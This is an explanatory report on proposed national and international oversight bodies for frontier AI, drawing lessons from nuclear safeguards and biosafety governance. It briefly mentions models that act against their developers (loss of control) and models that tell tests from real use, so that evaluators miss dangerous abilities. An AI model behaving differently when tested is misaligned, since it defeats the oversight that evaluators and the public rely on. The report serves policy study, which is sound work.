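# National and international oversight institutions proposed for advanced AI

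## What an oversight institution does, and why new ones are proposed

Oversight institutions for advanced AI are bodies that study, test, make rules for or inspect the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. A few exist. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates new models for the federal government, and the United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses the evidence for all member states. Many more are still only proposals, usually modeled on an older body. The most common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The proposals come from governments, UN officials, academics and AI companies, and the companies' involvement is one reason people argue about them.

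### Frontier models and the risks people name

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code or answering scientific questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable of them at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). A company or other body that trains such a model is a developer. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in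 China.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations needed. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations and so stay below a fixed compute threshold. California's legislators anticipated this and ordered a state department to review the definition every year.

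Proposals for new oversight institutions repeatedly cite the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Companies' security analyses show that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user and they cannot stop it. SB 53 covers all three under "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property.

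The fourth worry is automated AI research. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, capabilities could improve much faster than they have so far, and an institution that reports once a year would be describing models that developers had already replaced.

### The case for new institutions

Harm from a frontier model can extend beyond the country that regulates its developer. Someone can use a model trained in California to attack a hospital network in a country that had no say in how the developer tested it. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within the regulating state. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the lab's models in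 an emergency. She answered yes, according to a UN News story in allAfrica (2026). Barbados could write both demands into its own law, but as a small country it has little leverage over a foreign company that can decline to sell there.

Competition discourages caution, because a developer that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from each other. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). In principle, an agreement that covers all the competitors removes the disadvantage of being careful. It only works if each of them can see that the others are keeping it, which is why so many proposals include some form of monitoring.

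If developers hold the models and test results and employ most of the people who can interpret them, the public needs oversight bodies with their own scientists and a right of access. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, drew the opposite conclusion from the industry's greater expertise. In 2023 he said that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible", and wanted regulation left to the companies (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, 2023). Even a competent evaluator with access can miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found.

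### The case against

Many international lawyers think the world already has the rules it needs. According to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), they argue that human rights law, the law of war and the doctrine of state responsibility apply to any technology, and that lawyers have extended old law to new problems before, including submarines and cyberwar, with mixed success. A milder proposal is to give AI duties to existing agencies. Maas and Villalobos add that states have lately tended to prefer these routes to founding new organisations, which is a political reason to take them seriously even for someone who rejects the legal argument. The legal argument is stronger for some purposes than others, since state responsibility can assign blame after an injury but doesn't give anyone the job of testing a model before release.

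Another objection concerns timing. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the UN's scientific panel described the same dilemma in July 2026. Maas and Villalobos cite the scholar Huw Roberts, who observes that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before governments formally set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's response as requiring transparency first and using the information disclosed as the basis for later regulation. That seems a fair answer, because acting too early is a real danger when it means detailed prohibitions, but much less of one when a body only gathers evidence.

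The most common objection to company-backed proposals is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the UCLA professor Safiya Umoja Noble called it disheartening to see Congress let chief executives obtain "the terms that are most favorable to them". The ethicist Ravit Dotan relayed a concern among smaller AI companies that regulation might work only for big ones. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes exempting models below a high capability threshold, which would spare small firms but would also have spared OpenAI's own products at the time, whose risks the company judged comparable to those of other internet technologies. The academic literature also has ties to industry: Lewis Ho and two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and another worked at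 OpenAI.

The risk of capture does not favour self-regulation, the alternative Schmidt wanted, because self-regulation gives companies from the start the control that capture would give them later. A body that depends on developers for its money, staff and data will struggle to contradict them, so many proposals call for independent evaluators. These are outside bodies that have no financial stake in a developer and that test its models or review its risk assessment.

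### Two classifications

Ho and colleagues start from eight functions and group them into four model institutions.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate. The comparison is a hard one to live up to: a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI is thin.
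- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for air travel. Standard-setting is slow, however, and states have to want to join.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and spread access to it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. It might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.
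- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to models, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Developers may not want to share their models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the labs where the models get built.

They also map the functions onto goals, which is more useful than the four names because two governments can both ask for "an IAEA for AI" and want quite different things. An institution meant to harmonise regulation between countries only needs to set standards and help governments implement them. One meant to manage rivalry between states has to monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips.

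Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. They separate rule coordination from enforcement, which Ho and colleagues put in one organisation. They also add a forum where states reach political agreement and a body for emergencies, both missing from the earlier scheme. Their example of an emergency body is the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators.

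| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Existing body | Nearest model in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
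| Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Many proposals for enforcement are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but few people have worked out what an emergency body would do.

### How the functions fit together

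Both classifications cover international bodies, so they leave out much of the oversight done within countries. Oversight at both levels consists of assessing the science, conducting joint research and testing, writing ethical guidelines and industry standards, requiring disclosure, educating the public, regulating developers, and making international agreements and checking compliance with them. Access to AI matters here mainly because it could be an incentive for states to join.

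Most of these jobs produce something that another job uses. Suppose a scientific panel finds good evidence that models can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Joint testing teams turn the finding into a test that gives the same result in different laboratories. If the test is bad, everyone at the later stages is relying on the developer's word. A standards body writes the test into a technical standard, an agreed written specification that anyone can use to check a product or a management process. A disclosure law then requires developers to publish the result in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests, capabilities, limits and protections. A regulator reads the card and decides whether the developer may release the model, and on what terms. Finally, inspectors or technical monitors verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, and their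 findings go back to the panel as evidence.

Existing laws usually cover part of this sequence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as certain thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but the law does not require an official to approve a release.

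### Binding and soft law, national and international authority

SB 53 is binding law, with civil penalties for violations. Soft law consists of principles, codes and recommendations without legal force, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Soft law can still change behaviour. Ho and colleagues point out that many states that aren't full members of the Financial Action Task Force adopt its standards against money laundering because they consider it in their own interest. Soft law is also quicker to agree on, and it often comes before binding law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily, but California's legislators found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and in SB 53 they made the practice compulsory for large developers.

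A national authority can fine a company or forbid a sale. An international body normally deals with states, which accept obligations by treaty and then impose them on companies through their own laws. These bodies differ in how closely they can check a country's compliance. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments report on themselves, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reviews whether national rules meet its standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to sites. Countries have a reason to meet ICAO's standards because others can refuse flights from those that don't, and Ho and colleagues suggest similar import restrictions for AI.

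National law can also affect what companies do abroad without a treaty. Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, which is called the "Brussels Effect" when the market is the European Union. US export controls on chips also limit what developers in other countries can train.

### Chronology, 2023–2026

- May 2023: OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.
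- November 2023: The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders gave the mandate for the International AI Safety Report.
- 2024: UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which a United Nations timeline treats as the mandate for its work on AI governance.
- 2025: The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*.
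- September 2025: Guterres addressed a meeting of the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York, an event that Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes as part of a wider UN effort.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53.
- February 2026: Guterres announced the appointment of the panel's 40 experts at a summit in India.
- July 2026: The panel's preliminary report warned that science could not guarantee against catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI.
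- July 2026: Governments met in Geneva for the first full Global Dialogue, which the UN did not intend as a treaty negotiation, Gulf Daily News (2026) reported.
- July 2026: Governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.
- September 2026: President Trump gathered AI executives, who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).
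- September 2026: At the General Assembly 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, against three in 2017, by the count in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).
- November 2026: Guterres asked member states in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

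## The nuclear precedent

Most AI proposals that cite the IAEA would borrow its system of accounting and inspections, known as nuclear safeguards. The agency has run this system for more than sixty years, with mixed results.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The process starts with a declaration. A state with a comprehensive agreement must keep accounts of all its nuclear material and report to the IAEA what it holds and where, and what moves in or out. It also sends the IAEA the design of each facility so that inspectors can decide where to measure.

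The IAEA compares these reports with the operators' own records, and then inspectors visit to count items, weigh and sample material, and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. Cheating is possible at every step, and the IAEA lists falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

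Inspectors can't account for every gram of material, so the agency works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components, and sets deadlines for detecting a diversion. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives the deadlines below, which apply unless the agency has concluded that the state is hiding nothing.

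| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

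For metal, the detection deadline is longer than the conversion time, so even if the system works as designed, inspectors could discover the diversion after the components were finished. The accounting is also probabilistic. Inspectors plan their sampling for a 90% chance of detection where they want high assurance and 20% where they accept low assurance, and they usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

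When the numbers don't match, inspectors look for an innocent explanation. A discrepancy of a significant quantity or more, a broken seal, or a refusal to let inspectors in may count as an "anomaly". If the state can't clear up a serious problem, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and decides most questions by simple majority, with no veto.

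*IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that the Board can report a state without proving that it is building a bomb, if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson adds that the evidence for a finding of diversion should make diversion more likely than not, that not knowing what the material was for isn't enough, and that the agency has to investigate any reasonable explanation from the state. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the state to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. After that, the agency can recommend action but can't punish anyone, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

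### From the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

The first American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, went much further than inspection. Nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have kept its weapons until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They draw the lesson that a rival will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

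Eleven years later, governments settled for a bargain. Under the IAEA's Statute, the agency would help members obtain nuclear materials, equipment and training, and in return members would let it check that they didn't use this assistance for military purposes. These checks, known as safeguards, covered only what the agency supplied and whatever else states asked it to cover, so a country that built its own programme without help didn't have to accept inspections.

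The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, closed most of that gap. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but they only offer the IAEA a list of facilities from which it may choose which to inspect. The agency therefore inspects most thoroughly in countries that don't have nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that even this became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

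Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted inspections, and ran a secret nuclear weapons programme anyway. Inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War of 1991. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency had concentrated on material that states declared. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the agency the right and duty to check that a declaration is complete as well as correct. But inspectors lacked the information and access to do this well.

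The Additional Protocol of 1997 was created to address weaknesses in nuclear safeguards. States that voluntarily adopt it report on more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of those also had a protocol. A protocol lets the IAEA conclude, after a long evaluation, that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. A 2026 European Union statement says the agency has reached that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63.

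### North Korea and Iran

IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration didn't match their measurements. In April 1993 the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council, both for non-compliance and because the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted (IAEA 1993). A decade of negotiation followed. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which allows any party to leave on three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

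Iran's case has lasted longer. The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 over a secret nuclear programme, and the sanctions that followed brought Iran to negotiate. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States pulled out of the deal in 2018. Between 2020 and 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June 2025, it found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

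Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said the interim accord Iran signed with Washington in June 2026 gave inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China are Iran's allies and hold vetoes (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

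Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At that level, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. By November 2026 it had gone unchecked for about a year and a half, according to a joint complaint from four Western governments cited in Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack it, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

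The International Atomic Energy Agency could measure Iran's enriched uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram while Iran was letting inspectors in. Monitoring failed because the agency lost access, which depends on the state's consent. That consent is hard to keep when a finding against the state may be followed by sanctions or bombing.

### Licensing and peer review in the United States

National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a company may build a reactor. In the United States, that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in the 1970s by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission. The older agency had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

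An applicant files a safety analysis that covers the design, the site, possible accidents and the evidence that the plant would withstand them. NRC staff question it, a committee of outside experts reviews it separately, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. Under the older procedure, the company needs a permit to build and later a licence to operate. A newer procedure combines the two, but the NRC must still confirm that the finished plant meets the licence's criteria before the company loads fuel. After that, resident inspectors work at the site, and the NRC can fine the operator or order a shutdown.

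AI researchers most want to copy the burden of proof in nuclear regulation, which requires the company to show that its plant is safe. According to Hatz, Wasil and colleagues call this "affirmative safety" and propose that AI developers be required to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core behaves when a pump fails, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model. Licensing is also slow. The NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

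Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor had partly melted down that March. A presidential commission had criticized training, management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced people from other plants visits each plant, watches the staff at work and grades the plant's performance. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, but the public doesn't see them. A poor grade embarrasses a company in front of its peers and can also raise its insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires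 INPO membership. Companies have a financial interest in each other's competence as well, because federal law makes every reactor owner contribute when damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance.

INPO has needed the backing of the regulator, the NRC. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its top executives soon left.

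AI developers would find this arrangement harder to accept because they sell competing products and guard their methods, whereas utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies and lost little by showing each other how they worked. Developers also don't pay for each other's accidents. Trout, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, looks to nuclear liability law as a precedent for handling catastrophic AI accidents. A shared insurance pool of that kind might give developers a reason to care how carefully their competitors test their models.

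### What the research on the analogy found

Hatz collected 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance and sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic. Those on international institutions often discuss the IAEA, but most stress how different AI is from nuclear technology, and many argue against copying any single institution.

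Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races and warnings about what won't work, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. That seems right, but it is a modest defence. A warning from the Baruch Plan is not evidence that an inspectorate for AI would succeed. Works that use the analogy are also overrepresented in the sample, which included only those that drew on the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the 1940s proposals, raise the more basic problem that history contains only one case.

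### Testing the analogy

The most serious difference is that inspectors can measure nuclear material more reliably than they can measure an AI model's abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Baker, in Hatz's summary, argues that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on hardware such as AI chips. That may give inspectors something to count, but it doesn't establish an AI equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The IAEA's figures of 8 kg and 25 kg are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, whereas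 a compute threshold for dangerous AI has no such fixed basis.

The analogy is stronger for controlling suppliers. Exporters of nuclear technology agreed on "trigger lists" of items they would sell only under nuclear safeguards, so a country that wanted a reactor usually had to accept inspections. Sastry and colleagues argue that the concentrated chip supply chain offers similar leverage, but that data and algorithms don't. However, supplier clubs cause resentment among the countries outside them, a criticism that Emery-Xu and colleagues take seriously in their own proposal. Countries can also evade the controls, as Libya did when it bought centrifuge equipment from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

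Critics are only partly right to contrast visible reactors with invisible software, because nuclear sites can also be hard to find. Iraq hid a programme from inspectors who were already in the country, and Isfahan shows that a state can declare a plant without the agency knowing exactly where it is. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide because it draws so much power. But an outside observer can't tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers, whereas an environmental sample can reveal how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. Drawing on a missile treaty, Hickey proposes making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, though this is still a research goal.

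Nuclear technology also had civilian value, and the 1957 bargain depended on it. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal adapts that bargain to AI. Participating states would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI, while restricting inputs to states that stay out. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Its wider use would make the benefits a stronger inducement to join, but inspections would intrude on far more ordinary business. Enrichment levels help nuclear inspectors distinguish civilian from military use, since the reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5% and weapons need about 90%. This distinction is harder to draw for AI because the same model can help a student with chemistry homework and a terrorist with a weapon.

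Companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. This difference matters less than critics suggest, because private utilities have run most American reactors for decades under Nuclear Regulatory Commission licences. The harder problem is that an AI agreement would have to start with inspections of the United States and China, which have the most capable models. The IAEA inspects states without nuclear weapons most closely, and the leading nuclear powers never accepted comprehensive inspection by an international agency.

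Copying a model's weights has no good nuclear parallel. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner's inventory comes up 8 kg short. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Sastry and colleagues concede that releasing weights could undermine hardware controls. One defence of the analogy is that nuclear secrets leaked too. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, but control of fissile material still made bombs hard to build. Anyone with stolen weights would likewise need chips to run them. They would need far fewer than the developer used for training, so controlling chips would do more to hinder large-scale use than to stop a small group with one dangerous task.

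The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and dozens of states still don't have one, while AI developers replace their best models within months. Wasil argues that an agreement on AI would only have to last until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely. A later breakdown would then be a weaker objection to such an agreement, but the institution would still have to exist before the systems it was meant to govern.

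Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged by how quickly leaders after 1945 became willing to consider plans that would normally have looked naive. Several critics answer that AI has had no Hiroshima to create a consensus about the danger. They may be overestimating Hiroshima's effect, because governments received a plan for international control within a year of the bombing and still failed to agree on it.

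## The biological precedent

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a scarce material. Biology has no equivalent, because a dangerous culture can grow from a few cells and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. In this respect, biology is more like AI than nuclear technology is. Scientists have tried to control the risk by setting rules for their own laboratories. Governments have tried to control it with a weapons ban, which has no inspectors, and a duty to warn each other about outbreaks. The laboratory rules and the weapons ban turned 50 within weeks of each other. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the first and states organised the second.

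### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1973 a group of them wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from tumour viruses, and as far as anyone knows, they complied.

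The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to let most of the work resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

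| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should be no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
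| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The weakened host bacteria mattered as much as the airlocks, because bacteria that can't survive outside the lab are also a barrier. The participants also postponed some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into its Guidelines in 1976. A scientist assessed the risk of a project and registered it with the institution's biosafety committee. At first, an NIH office also reviewed the project before work could start. The committee had at least five members, a fifth of them from outside the institution, and nobody could review their own project. Institutions had 30 days to report accidents. If an institution broke the rules,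 NIH could cut off money for the project or for all such research there.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reviewed the system in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) and found that expert review could catch problems. One application failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A member of NIH's advisory committee happened to know the species, and the committee rejected the application.

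NIH loosened the rules quickly as scientists learned more about the risks. In 1978 it stopped reviewing most experiments in advance. Under the November 1980 revision, about 97% of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review, and about 85% could go ahead at the lowest containment levels.

The Guidelines didn't bind private companies. A company could submit its projects voluntarily, but it could withhold information as a trade secret, and NIH couldn't penalize it for breaking the rules. The advisory committee had been considering applications for industrial production since September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. Even so, OTA found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules. Companies wanted to avoid legislation, and a court would probably have treated the Guidelines as the standard of care in a negligence suit. OTA worried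 more about companies that entered the field later and hadn't experienced the period when a law seemed inevitable.

Congress considered several bills but passed no such law, partly because the Guidelines were working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. Some cities made their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which acted after a review by a citizens' panel. NIH was never comfortable as an enforcer. Its job was to promote research, and in 1980 its director said publicly that it must avoid the role of regulator. OTA also criticised how narrowly the scientists had framed the question. The committee that wrote the original Guidelines had one nonscientist, and its task was to make the research safe, not to decide whether it should be done.

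The gap for private work remains. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards. The policy would apply to every relevant project at an institution that receives any NIH money, including those funded by others, but it would only encourage other laboratories to follow it. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours. NIH planned to publish the final policy in fall 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026). A separate new US policy on dangerous pathogens also concerns federally funded work. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will confuse researchers about which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

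### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

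The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this but had no right to inspect the plant. Confirmation came only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention did not require states to submit declarations like the one nuclear inspectors checked when they caught North Korea.

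Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. The first objection was serious, because a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and there is no threshold for bacteria like the 8 kg of plutonium in the nuclear rules. But the talks ended without producing even a weaker system. The convention's support unit in Geneva has about four staff, while the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons has around 500.

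In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because the group works by consensus and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and on the first day in August delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes. Countries also disagree about exports of biological materials and technology. Some want easier access, and others want to keep their right to refuse, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*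 (2026).

The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". An agreement would create one mechanism to review new science and another to help poorer countries, but it would not provide for inspectors, because the text on verification deals largely with what future discussions might cover.

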